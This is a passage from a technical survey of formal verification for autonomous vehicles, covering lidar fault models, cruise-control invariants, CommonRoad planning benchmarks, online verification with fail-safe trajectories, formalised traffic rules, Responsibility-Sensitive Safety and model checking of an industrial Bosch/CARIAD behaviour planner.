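One possible fix is to let any five of the 21 rays fail at any time. This would cover many reflections without data from the hallway, but there are 20,349 ways to choose five rays, and the choice could change at each of the 70 steps. It would also allow faults that no real wall produces and that the controller might be unable to handle.

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) instead learned where the faults occur. They kept the original lidar model and added a network that predicts, from the car's position and heading, which rays will fail. The combined model sets those readings to the lidar's maximum range. They trained the network on 115 recorded drives from the F1/10 experiments, after estimating the car's position at each moment from the scans. They also trained a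 "denoiser", a small network that turns a faulty scan back into a clean one, so that they could keep the original controller.

Waite and colleagues then verified one TD3 controller together with the denoiser and the learned fault model. They proved that it gets around the corner safely from anywhere in the 20 cm strip. They split the proof into 8,236 pieces, which took almost three hours each on average, or about 2.8 years of processor time in total. The proof covers only about the first metre of the second hallway, because the recorded drives ended around there and the fault model isn't reliable beyond that.

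This is a better model of the hallway than the original, but it also has weaknesses. The version used in the proof predicts an entire scan's faults correctly for 87% of the recorded scans. At that rate, a seven-second drive would contain about nine scans with at least one wrong prediction, and the proof doesn't account for these errors. Waite and colleagues also had too little data to set any aside for testing, so they measured the 87% on their training scans.

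They therefore compared simulated crash rates with real ones, and report that the two were very close. This was true for several controllers, but one DDPG controller was safe in 88% of simulated runs and in only four of ten real ones. If the true rate were 88%, the probability of four or fewer safe runs in ten would be about 0.04%, so the fault model must be missing something that affects this controller. Waite and colleagues left testing the new system on the physical car to future work, so it's unknown whether the denoiser would have prevented the crashes.

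### Adaptive cruise control as a benchmark

Most closed-loop benchmarks avoid the sensor problem by giving the network a few accurate numbers. The standard example from driving is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The version in JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, the documentation of a reachability tool, describes each of the two cars by its position $x$, speed $v$ and acceleration $\gamma$:

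$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = \gamma, \qquad \dot\gamma = -2\gamma + 2a - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration that the controller requests, and a dot means the rate of change. The car responds with a delay and reaches about 63% of the requested acceleration after half a second. If the controller requests braking at 2 m/s² for five seconds, the car travels about 4.5 m further than one whose brakes respond immediately. The last term acts like air resistance. It reduces the final acceleration by only 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s, but it makes the equations nonlinear, so a tool has to bound the solution instead of calculating it exactly.

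Developers compare closed-loop tools on problems like this in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for the verification of continuous and hybrid systems. A hybrid system combines continuous movement with abrupt switches, such as a lidar ray moving from one wall to another. In the 2026 category for neural network controllers, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*). The results depend partly on how each team sets up the problem. In the 2025 competition, immrax used a different abstraction from the other tools, which led to different results for a pendulum and an attitude-control problem (Manzanas Lopez, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 AINNCS*).

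A reachability proof usually covers a fixed number of seconds, which is awkward for cruise control because a motorway journey can last for hours. One alternative is to find an invariant, a set of safe states that the car can never leave. Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s² and the car ahead keeps a constant speed. A natural candidate is the set of states in which there is still room to brake:

$$d \ge \frac{c^2}{2 \times 5} \qquad \text{whenever } c > 0.$$

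At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car needs a gap of at least 10 m. Suppose the gap is 10.5 m and the network decides every 0.1 seconds. If the car doesn't brake, the gap falls to 9.5 m and the car leaves the set. If it brakes fully, the closing speed falls to 9.5 m/s and the gap to 9.525 m, but the car now needs only 9.025 m, so it stays in the set. If a verifier proves that the network makes an acceptable choice in every state in the set, the car stays safe for a journey of any length, at least in the model. The proof has to cover only one decision, so no overestimate builds up over time. However, the condition contains $c^2$, and the first version of VNN-COMP's specification language allowed only linear conditions.

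The new version allows nonlinear ones. In 2026 the competition added a benchmark called "adaptive cruise control non-linear", which exists only in the new format. Its name and format suggest a check of this kind. Ladner and colleagues list it in the extended track with one network, 50 instances and a total time limit of 1.4 hours, or about 100 seconds per instance.

Another benchmark, cersyve, checks invariants. Its nine control tasks have two to six state variables, and each comes with a learned function that marks some states as safe. The benchmark combines the controller and the equations of motion into a single network. A verifier then has to prove, over the whole range of states, that the marked states satisfy the safety constraint and that the system never leaves them.

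### Automated parking and a Lego road

Two other studies applied verifiers to learned controllers without modelling the vehicle's motion. *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, by Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, with co-authors from Audi, examines a network that parks a simulated Audi e-tron in CARLA. The network takes 61 lidar rays and some vehicle signals from the last five time steps as input, and sets the throttle, brake, steering and direction. It parks successfully in 96% of simulated attempts.

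The researchers picked one moment from each of three successful parking manoeuvres and defined two dangerous commands for each. In the first scene, for example, cars are parked on both sides of the space, so the network must not accelerate hard to the left or right. Using the verifier Marabou, the researchers confirmed that the network gives none of the six commands.

These results add little to an ordinary test, because every input had a fixed value and running the network once on each of the three scenes would have given the same answers. Bellotti and colleagues leave verifying input ranges to future work. The output conditions also leave out some unsafe commands. In the second scene, another car is behind the vehicle, and the forbidden commands are reversing with a throttle between 0.05 and 0.5 or above 0.75, so a network that reversed towards the other car at 0.6 would pass both checks.

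The study's sampling experiment is more informative. Bellotti and colleagues added random noise to the lidar readings, 1,000 times for each setting, and used Marabou to check each noisy input. In 11% of cases with one type of noise, the network gave the forbidden command to accelerate hard to the left. As the noise increased, the network often stopped the vehicle, which the researchers consider a safe moment to hand control back to the driver. The network had not trained with such noise. They suggest that the heavy penalty for collisions taught it to move only when the way was clear. However, very strong noise also takes the readings outside the range used in training, where stopping may be accidental.

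For *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) at Maynooth University used a JetBot, a small robot vehicle that runs on NVIDIA's low-power Jetson Nano computer, to take 385 photographs on a road made of Lego plates. They trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to locate the centre of the track in 112 × 112 pixel greyscale images. The property to verify was local robustness, which limits how far the predicted point may move when the image changes slightly.

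Bukhari and colleagues trained one network normally and another to reduce both the usual prediction error and a measure of how badly the network violated the property. In tests, the second network satisfied the property far more often than the first.

No verifier proved the property for either network, despite the paper's title. Bukhari and colleagues found α,β-CROWN unsuitable without modification because their network outputs coordinates instead of a class. Several other tools rejected the network or stopped with an error, and one ran but gave no answer. NNV returned bounds, but they were almost useless. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on a normalised scale, the bounds allowed the horizontal position of the track centre to be anywhere from pixel 9 to pixel 107. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that change is about a quarter of one brightness level, too small to appear in a stored 8-bit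 image. The bounds for the second network were no tighter.

Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to input changes. The bounds may equally be wide because NNV overestimates, since they don't identify an actual image for which the prediction moves that far. An attack that searched for such an image would help determine which explanation is right.

### Estimating risk from repeated drives

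The closed-loop tools described here are far from able to verify a complete driving system with several cameras and large networks for perception and planning. But anyone with a simulator can run the whole system many times and count the failures, without knowing how it works inside. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) applies a statistical approach of this kind to the F1/10 car, with random noise on each of the 21 lidar distances, to estimate the risk that the car hits a wall. Verisig, in contrast, is designed to prove that the car never does.

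The statistics are the same as for Kalra and Paddock's test miles. If a system completes 10,000 independent simulated drives without a failure, its failure rate on such drives is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

Such a guarantee can miss a small dangerous region that a proof would have to cover. Suppose a controller crashes only when it starts in a particular 1 mm of the 20 cm strip, or 0.5% of it. A hundred random starts would have a 61% chance of missing this region. Verisig would either report that it can't prove the safety property there or fail to finish.

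The guarantee also holds only for the mix of drives that the engineer simulated. If 5% of real hallways have shiny walls and the simulator has none, the car could complete 10,000 simulated runs without a crash and still crash in every real hallway with shiny walls. A closed-loop proof has the same weakness when its sensor model leaves out reflections.

However, a statistical guarantee, unlike a proof, can come from runs of the physical car without a model of its sensors, but collecting enough runs is difficult. Ten safe runs out of ten show with 95% confidence only that a controller is safe at least 74% of the time, and with nine safe runs this bound falls to 61%. The runs in the unchanged hallway were still enough to expose the reflections, and all 120 took a total of 14 minutes of driving.

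## Motion planners, traffic rules and the CommonRoad scenarios

A motion planner chooses the path and speed a car will follow over the next few seconds. It works from a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, so a property such as "the car hits nothing" is easy to state in metres and seconds. The property is hard to verify because the same plan can be harmless or fatal depending on what other road users do next.

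### How CommonRoad builds a planning problem

Many researchers in this field use CommonRoad, a free collection of planning problems from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger (2017) introduced it because published experiments left out details needed to reproduce them. Each benchmark's identifier specifies the vehicle model, the cost function and the scenario.

Each CommonRoad scenario contains a map made of short road segments, the other road users, a starting state and a goal region. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others are made by hand because most recorded traffic is not dangerous. In the paper's worked example, the car is surrounded by traffic recorded on the US 101 highway, and the planner has to get it into the leftmost lane within 5.5 to 6 seconds.

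The vehicle model can range from a point with limited acceleration to a set of equations with 29 state variables that cover suspension and tyres. When Althoff and colleagues simulated a BMW 320i in a left-hand bend at 15 m/s, the bicycle model without tyre slip turned most tightly and the detailed model ran widest. A trajectory drivable in one model may therefore be impossible in another.

The cost function ranks the plans that reach the goal. It is a weighted sum of terms such as acceleration and deviation from a desired speed, each squared and added up over time. With the weights in the worked example, driving 2 m/s below the desired speed for 5.5 seconds adds $20 \times 2^2 \times 5.5 = 440$ to the cost, and accelerating at 1 m/s² for the same time adds 275. Avoiding collisions and obeying speed limits are separate constraints that every valid plan must meet.

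### Which checks are proofs

*CommonRoad Drivability Checker* (Pek, Rusinov and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that checks whether a finished trajectory avoids collisions, stays on the road and is feasible for the vehicle. The last two checks depend only on the map and the vehicle model, so their results are as reliable as that map and model.

The meaning of the collision check depends on how the scenario describes the other road users. If each one has a single recorded trajectory, the check tests the planner against only one future, the one that occurred with a different driver in the planner's place. The recorded cars also don't react, so if the planner pulls out in front of one, the result may be a crash that a real driver would have prevented. According to *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), CommonRoad has interactive scenarios as well as these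 fixed ones.

A scenario can instead give each road user an occupancy set, the area it might occupy at each moment. If the same geometric check shows that the planned trajectory stays clear of all these sets, including between time steps, it proves that no behaviour the sets cover can lead to a collision.

*PlanNetX* (2024) tests a learned planner on 1,540 scenarios, some converted from recordings of German motorways and others generated to include braking, cut-ins and changes of speed limit. The scenarios average 6.5 seconds, so the whole test covers about 2.8 hours of driving. Newer tools make such tests more varied. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) generates scenarios and runs the open-source planner FrenetiX in them, and *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) lets people drive the other cars in a simulator and exports the result as a scenario. *CommonUppRoad* (2024) uses CommonRoad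 for proofs. It converts the scenarios into models for the model checker UPPAAL, partly to find out how large a planning problem the checker can handle.

### Set-based prediction

Set-based prediction computes the occupancy sets by applying reachability analysis to the other road users, starting from their measured states and assumed limits on how they move. Suppose a car ahead is driving at 10 m/s, can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², never exceeds 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) and never reverses. Full braking and full acceleration up to the speed limit give the following minimum and maximum distances from its present position.

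| Time | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Width of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 12.4 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | 26.3 m | 16.3 m |
| 3 s | 10 m | 40.2 m | 30.2 m |
| 5 s | 10 m | 68.0 m | 58.0 m |

A real tool also accounts for the car's dimensions, sideways movement and measurement error. It uses traffic law to rule out some positions, for example by assuming that drivers keep to the permitted direction of their lane. Without such assumptions, the sets of possible positions would soon cover the whole road.

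### A plan with a verified fallback

Online verification repeats this computation while the car is driving and checks each new plan before the car executes it. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff), the ordinary planner plans an intended trajectory that only has to avoid the most likely movements of other road users. The verifier finds the last moment on this trajectory from which the car can still escape every predicted set. From there it computes a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.

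For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s toward a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead needs 15.5 m to stop: 3 m during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 12.5 m while braking at 4 m/s². It can follow any plan that holds its lane and speed for another 2.45 seconds, even one that would later hit the obstacle, because it can still stop after that. The verifier approves those 2.45 seconds together with the braking that follows. If the planner produces a better plan in the meantime, the verifier approves a new combination and the car never brakes. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the braking already approved as its fallback.

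The proof works by induction, like the proof of the cruise control invariant. The car starts with a verified fallback and replaces it only with another verified fallback, so it always has one.

Pek and Althoff tested this in 127 drives with a BMW 7-series, which avoided a collision in every drive. They describe three of the drives in detail. In the first, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side as it approached a foam dummy of another car. The fallback started after seven seconds and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In the second, another car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In the third, a pedestrian entered the lane at 1.5 m/s and the BMW moved into the next lane, with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in all the drives. The verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

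These drives show that a real car can follow the computed fallbacks and that the method tolerates an arbitrarily bad planner. They provide little evidence about the predictions, because the car that cut in existed only in the BMW's computer and the pedestrian was a foam figure whose movement Pek and Althoff simulated.

The method in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) verifies legal safety, which means that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users do only what traffic rules allow. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a collision with a driver who runs a red light.

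### From a paragraph of law to a formula

A proof that a vehicle drives legally needs a precise definition of legality. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) wrote one for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, using the national traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first wrote each rule in plain language that a lawyer could check, then defined its terms geometrically and combined them into a formula.

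The rule on following distance requires a car to keep a safe distance from every car ahead of it in its lane. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car behind has a few seconds to restore it. With $e$ for the automated car and $o$ for the other one, the formula is

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane}(e,o) \wedge \text{in front}(e,o) \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\text{starts cut-in}(o,e) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe distance}(e,o)\Big).$$

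$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the last three seconds". Each term has its own definition. For example, $o$ is in front if its rear bumper is ahead of $e$'s front bumper. The distance is safe if it exceeds

$$\frac{v_e^2}{2a_e} - \frac{v_o^2}{2a_o} + v_e t_d,$$

which is the stopping distance of the car behind minus that of the car in front, plus the distance covered during the reaction time $t_d$. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking at $a_e = 10$ m/s² and $a_o = 10.5$ m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the required gap is 11.1 m.

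If a third car cuts in 6 m ahead at the same speed, the car behind has three seconds under the formula to restore the required distance. If it slows at 0.5 m/s² during that time, the gap grows to 8.25 m and the required distance falls to 6.3 m, so the car meets the rule again.

The three-second limit requires metric temporal logic, which can express durations. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses rules for dual carriageways in the simpler linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events. The program that checks a rule can also contain mistakes, so *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2020) presents a checker for the distance rule with a formal proof that it is correct.

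### How often people break the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to more than 2,500 vehicles that a drone had filmed on German motorways, each for several seconds. Of these, 62.9% kept a safe distance throughout, 77.9% kept to the speed limit, and only 36.6% obeyed all the rules checked.

At most 1.8% of vehicles broke more than one rule, since the shares that broke each rule add up to 65.3% and 63.4% broke at least one. Tailgaters and speeders were almost entirely different drivers, perhaps because a driver stuck behind another car can't speed.

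Many of these violations may be trivial. The formula requires a safe distance at every moment, so one short lapse counts as much as a minute of tailgating. A driver travelling at 35 m/s behind a car travelling at 25 m/s needs a gap of 42 m, and breaks the rule by waiting until the gap is 40 m to change lanes, although this may be ordinary overtaking. A lorry breaks the speed rule at 81 km/h because the formula has no tolerance above 80.

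However, the distance rule is lenient towards human drivers, because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which few people can achieve. With a reaction time of one second, the required gap at 30 m/s would be 32 m instead of 11 m, and more drivers would fail. The perfect scores on some other rules are also uninformative. For example, every vehicle obeyed the rule on forming an emergency lane because the recordings contain no situation in which it applied.

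The 37% of drivers who broke the distance rule didn't necessarily drive dangerously, and a court might not have fined them. A more useful output would include how badly each driver broke the rule. Signal temporal logic can measure this. For example, if the rule requires a gap of 11.1 m and the driver leaves 10 m, the shortfall is 1.1 m. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists such measures among the advantages of temporal logic. It also describes rulebooks, which rank rules by importance for cases where a car can't obey all of them, such as when it has to cross a line to avoid an obstacle. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines these rankings with measures of how badly each rule is broken. Its planner is lexicographic, meaning that it first minimises violations of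 the most important rule and uses the next rule only to choose among plans that are equally good on the first.

### The distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The three work at Mobileye, which develops driving systems. RSS covers following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and the duty to avoid a crash when that is possible without causing another.

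For following distance, they assume that the front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{front}}$. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or more. With speeds $v_r$ for the rear car and $v_f$ for the front car, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right\}.$$

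Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, rear acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then covers another $22^2/8 = 60.5$ m while braking. The front car needs $20^2/16 = 25$ m to stop, so the gap has to be $21 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ m.

The rear car may drive freely while the gap is larger than this. Once the gap becomes too small, the car has to respond within $\rho$ and then brake until the gap is safe again or it stops. The formula guarantees enough room for that response, so each dangerous period ends without a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this by induction to a whole journey. A car can also handle each neighbour separately and follow the strictest of the resulting acceleration limits, which keeps the computation small in dense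 traffic.

The result depends heavily on the braking assumptions. The last column of the table gives the flow if every car in a lane is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Rear braking | Front braking | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,080 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 81.5 m | 830 |
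| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26.3 m | 2,300 |

A developer can measure the rear car's braking but has to guess how hard the front car can brake. If the gap is 56.5 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap is 5 m too short. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car hits the front car at 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in such cases and want regulators to set the values.

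At 20 m/s, Maierhofer and colleagues' parameters give a safe distance of 7 m, an eighth of the 56.5 m above. Both distances come from the same kind of calculation and rule out a collision if their assumptions hold. But if a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 6 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 10.5 m/s², the rear car needs 20 m, and a 7 m gap is too short to prevent a crash.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticizes RSS for stating its rules as equations of motion without a logic for deriving their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this by proving in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that RSS prevents collisions along the lane, and it carries the guarantee over to compiled Python code. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object in their work on intersection rules that the RSS rules have no legal basis.

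### Are worst-case planners too cautious?

A car that had to avoid every position in the earlier table for five seconds would keep clear of a 58 m stretch of road for each car it met, and might never join a busy motorway. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise note that, without a limit on the front car's braking, their formula would require a driver to treat every car ahead as stationary.

A more comfortable fallback also makes the predicted sets larger. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler fallback takes longer, so the prediction has to reach further ahead. From 13.9 m/s, a car takes seven seconds to stop at 2 m/s² and half as long at 4 m/s². The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

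Pek and Althoff reply that only the fallback has to avoid the worst case. To test how much caution remains, they recorded a human driving a 17 km route between two BMW sites in and near Munich four times on one afternoon in March 2019. They then ran the verifier on the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended plan. On the drive with the most interventions, the verifier approved 6,056 of 6,157 plans, or 98.4%. They examined the other 101 by hand.

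| Why the verifier rejected the plan | Cases | Pek and Althoff's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | justified |
| Uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | unjustified |
| Solver found no fallback although one existed | 14 | unjustified |
| Car ahead left the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

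The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, so the verifier checked a plan about every 0.22 seconds. At that rate, the 54 unjustified rejections in the worst of the four drives add up to about 12 seconds of unnecessary intervention. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection.

Pek and Althoff argue that passengers wouldn't immediately notice the longest unjustified intervention, which would have slowed the car by 30% over 1.75 seconds. That seems optimistic, because at the route's average speed of 12.3 m/s it means braking at about 2.1 m/s², just above Maierhofer and colleagues' 2 m/s² threshold for abrupt braking. A driver close behind would notice too, but the recordings can't show how traffic would respond because a human drove throughout. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a TUM press release about the 2020 study, Althoff says that simulations showed no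 loss of driving performance.

Adding right-of-way rules to the prediction would easily remove the largest group of unjustified rejections. The car would no longer plan for oncoming drivers who turn across its path when they should wait, so it would drive more smoothly. However, the proof would then hold only if other drivers give way when they should.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for this reliance, because other road users may not follow its common-sense rules. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, since it assumes legal behaviour and most of the drivers in Maierhofer and colleagues' data broke at least one rule. They note that the prediction can adjust when an individual road user misbehaves, but people can exceed some of its limits without breaking the law. It assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child easily exceeds. It also limits other vehicles'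 acceleration to 5 m/s². If that limit applies to braking as well, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 13.9 m/s will stop 7 m short of the nearest stopping point the prediction allows.

### Learned planners and language models

Online verification avoids the size limits that stopped the neural network verifiers. It checks each trajectory a planner produces, so the planner can be a network of any size, but the proof has to be repeated for every plan instead of being done once for the network. Pek and Althoff's deliberately bad planner could equally have been a badly trained network. They don't use machine learning for the fallback, because the fallback has to meet strict time limits and be open to inspection.

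*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the same idea into a system that chooses among several driving behaviours. Each behaviour must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan, and a verifier checks that trajectory against the worst-case positions of other road users.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability analysis to decisions made by a large language model, such as continuing to follow the car ahead. The system computes the states that its own car could reach under that decision and removes those that might lead to a collision with the other car at any of its predicted positions. It can also remove states that break the safe-distance rule. If no states remain, no trajectory can carry out the decision safely. A parallel computation keeps a fail-safe solution ready.

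SanDRA uses the most likely trajectories of other vehicles to discard options that would break traffic rules, and set-based prediction to rule out collisions. A learned predictor could supply the likely trajectories without anyone having to verify it. If it were wrong, the car might break a rule or choose an awkward manoeuvre, but the collision guarantee would still hold under its own assumptions.

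That guarantee doesn't extend to perception, because Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the verifier computes no occupancy set for them and will accept a plan that hits them.

Alpamayo R1, the large driving model in the fog tests, took at least 8 seconds to compute a plan for the next 6.4 seconds. A car using it with a verified fallback would reach the end of each plan before the next one was ready, and would have to start braking every time.

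## Model checking an industrial behaviour planner at Bosch and CARIAD

In many driving systems, a behaviour planner chooses a manoeuvre, such as following a lane or changing lanes, before a motion planner computes the path. The behaviour planner is often ordinary code, which suits model checking better than neural networks do. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024) applied model checking to a behaviour planner that Bosch and CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, were developing together. Model checking revealed two faults that could cause a crash.

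### Checking code that keeps changing

The planner is part of Highway Pilot, which drives on motorways and similar roads. Its developers were still adding features. The verification team was supposed to observe their work without interfering, and could not rewrite the C++ code to suit its tools.

The team wanted its checks to run as part of continuous integration, in which developers merge small changes often and a server tests each one automatically. A hand-written model of the planner would soon be out of date. Suppose the planner treats a lane as free if there are 50 m of space, and a developer lowers this to 40 m. The hand-written model would still use 50 m, so a proof about it would apply only to the old planner. The team therefore built a toolchain that extracts the model from the current code.

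The study analysed an excerpt of the planner, more than 1,000 lines long, that decides when to move to the faster lane. The main aim was to find dangerous situations that test drives and simulations had missed, not yet to prove the planner correct.

The real code is confidential, so König and colleagues also wrote a mock planner of about 100 lines with the same two faults. The faults and the published running times come from the real planner, but the only proof that a planner avoids crashes comes from the mock.

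### From C++ to a replayable traffic scene

The planner and the traffic model use different names for the same quantities. For example, the car's speed may be `agent.v` in the planner and `ego.v` in the traffic model. A developer links the two with an "aka" tag in a comment next to the planner's variable. The parser vfm, which the Bosch and CARIAD alliance developed, reads the code and its tags, then translates the planner into K2, a simple programming language with a precisely defined meaning. The tool Kratos2 then translates K2 into SMV, the input language of the model checker nuXmv. The traffic model is already in SMV, and the toolchain generates a file that connects it to the planner.

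An SMV model consists of variables $X$, a formula $I(X)$ for the permitted starting states and a formula $T(X, X')$ for the permitted steps from one state to the next. Suppose the planner starts a lane change when more than 50 m are free on the left and the car ahead is at least 5 m/s slower. This rule becomes part of $T$:

$$\text{start}' = (d_{\text{left}} > 50) \wedge (v - v_{\text{front}} \ge 5).$$

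If $P$ is the property to verify, a violation after $k$ steps is a solution of

$$I(X_0) \wedge T(X_0, X_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(X_{k-1}, X_k) \wedge \neg P(X_k).$$

A bounded search tries this for larger and larger $k$. It can find violations but never prove that there are none, so it runs forever on a correct planner unless someone stops it. An unbounded search also looks for a proof that covers any number of steps.

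A counterexample gives the value of every variable at every step. The toolchain turns these values into pictures of the traffic and a file in OpenSCENARIO 2, a standard format for driving scenarios. Developers can then replay the scene in a simulator with the complete driving software. The toolchain can't yet show them which lines of C++ caused the violation.

Before settling on the route through K2, the team tried two shortcuts, translating C++ directly into SMV and writing the traffic model in C++. It abandoned both because the current setup performed far better.

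### Three lanes and one-second steps

The traffic model, which König and colleagues call the environment model, has three straight lanes in one direction and an adjustable number of cars around the ego car, which the planner controls. Every second, each of the other cars chooses a whole-number acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s². It can also start a lane change, first indicating and then moving across the line. It can abort at either stage, and returns to its old lane if it has already started to cross. The length of each stage can vary within set limits.

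nuXmv has to account for every combination of these choices. Two cars with 15 possible accelerations each can behave in $15^{12}$ ways over six seconds, or about 130 trillion, even without changing lanes. The model checker doesn't run through them one by one but reasons about the formulas that describe them all.

The fixed time step makes the formulas simpler. A car with speed $v$ and constant acceleration $a$ travels $v + a/2$ metres in one second, which is linear in both unknowns. If the step length also varied, the formulas would contain products of unknowns and be much harder to solve.

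However, the search will miss a crash that happens entirely between two steps unless the model also checks the time in between. A car closing at 25 m/s could be 12 m behind another car at one step and 13 m ahead of it at the next. If both are 5 m long and in the same lane, one must have driven through the other, although they don't overlap at either step. König and colleagues consider one-second steps fine enough to find useful faults, but leave open how fine they would have to be for a proof.

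The planner receives exact positions and speeds, and the ego car carries out its commands exactly. But the planner's input covers at most three gaps in the scene, one in its own lane and one in each neighbouring lane. For each gap, it gives the distance, speed and acceleration of the car at the front and the car at the rear. Both faults result from information that this input leaves out.

### Excluding collisions that no planner could avoid

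If the other cars could do anything, the model checker would always find a crash. Suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s and another car pulls in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s, then brakes at 8 m/s². The other car stops within 25 m, while the ego car needs 56 m even if it brakes equally hard at once. It would have needed a gap of at least 31 m to avoid a crash, so this counterexample is not evidence of a fault in the planner.

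König and colleagues therefore restricted the other cars to behaviour that always lets the ego car avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The team used unbounded model checking to prove that its traffic model obeys this restriction. The team also proved that the cars listed in the gaps are always the nearest ones in their lanes. These proofs matter because a mistake in the traffic model could produce false alarms or hide real faults.

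The restriction allows some very aggressive driving. A real car that reacts after 0.3 seconds travels another 9 m at 30 m/s, so it might crash in situations that are avoidable in the model. A proof that relies on braking at 8 m/s² also doesn't hold on a wet road where the ego car can only brake at 5 m/s², because it would need 90 m to stop instead of 56 m.

### A braking car hidden behind the car ahead

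The team checked a property called `!blamable_crash`, where the exclamation mark means "not". It holds if the ego car never overlaps with a car in front of it. nuXmv found a violation in which the planner reacts to the wrong car. The table gives the speeds of the ego car, the car directly ahead and a car further ahead. The five other cars in the scene don't cause the crash.

| Step | Ego car | Car directly ahead | Car further ahead |
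|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 m/s | 35 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 2 | 21 m/s | 35 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 3 | 23 m/s | 27 m/s | 31 m/s |
| 4 | 25 m/s | 21 m/s | 23 m/s |
| 5 | 17 m/s | 17 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 6 | 9 m/s | 13 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 7 | 11 m/s | 19 m/s | 0 m/s |

At step 6, the car directly ahead is moving into the middle lane but is still partly in the ego car's lane, so it remains the front car in the gap. It accelerates, and the ego car speeds up too. The car further ahead is braking to a stop, but the planner has no information about it because the gap can hold only one front car. In the last second, the ego car covers about 10 m and the stopping car about 4 m, and they collide. If the ego car had kept braking at 8 m/s², it would have covered only 5 m.

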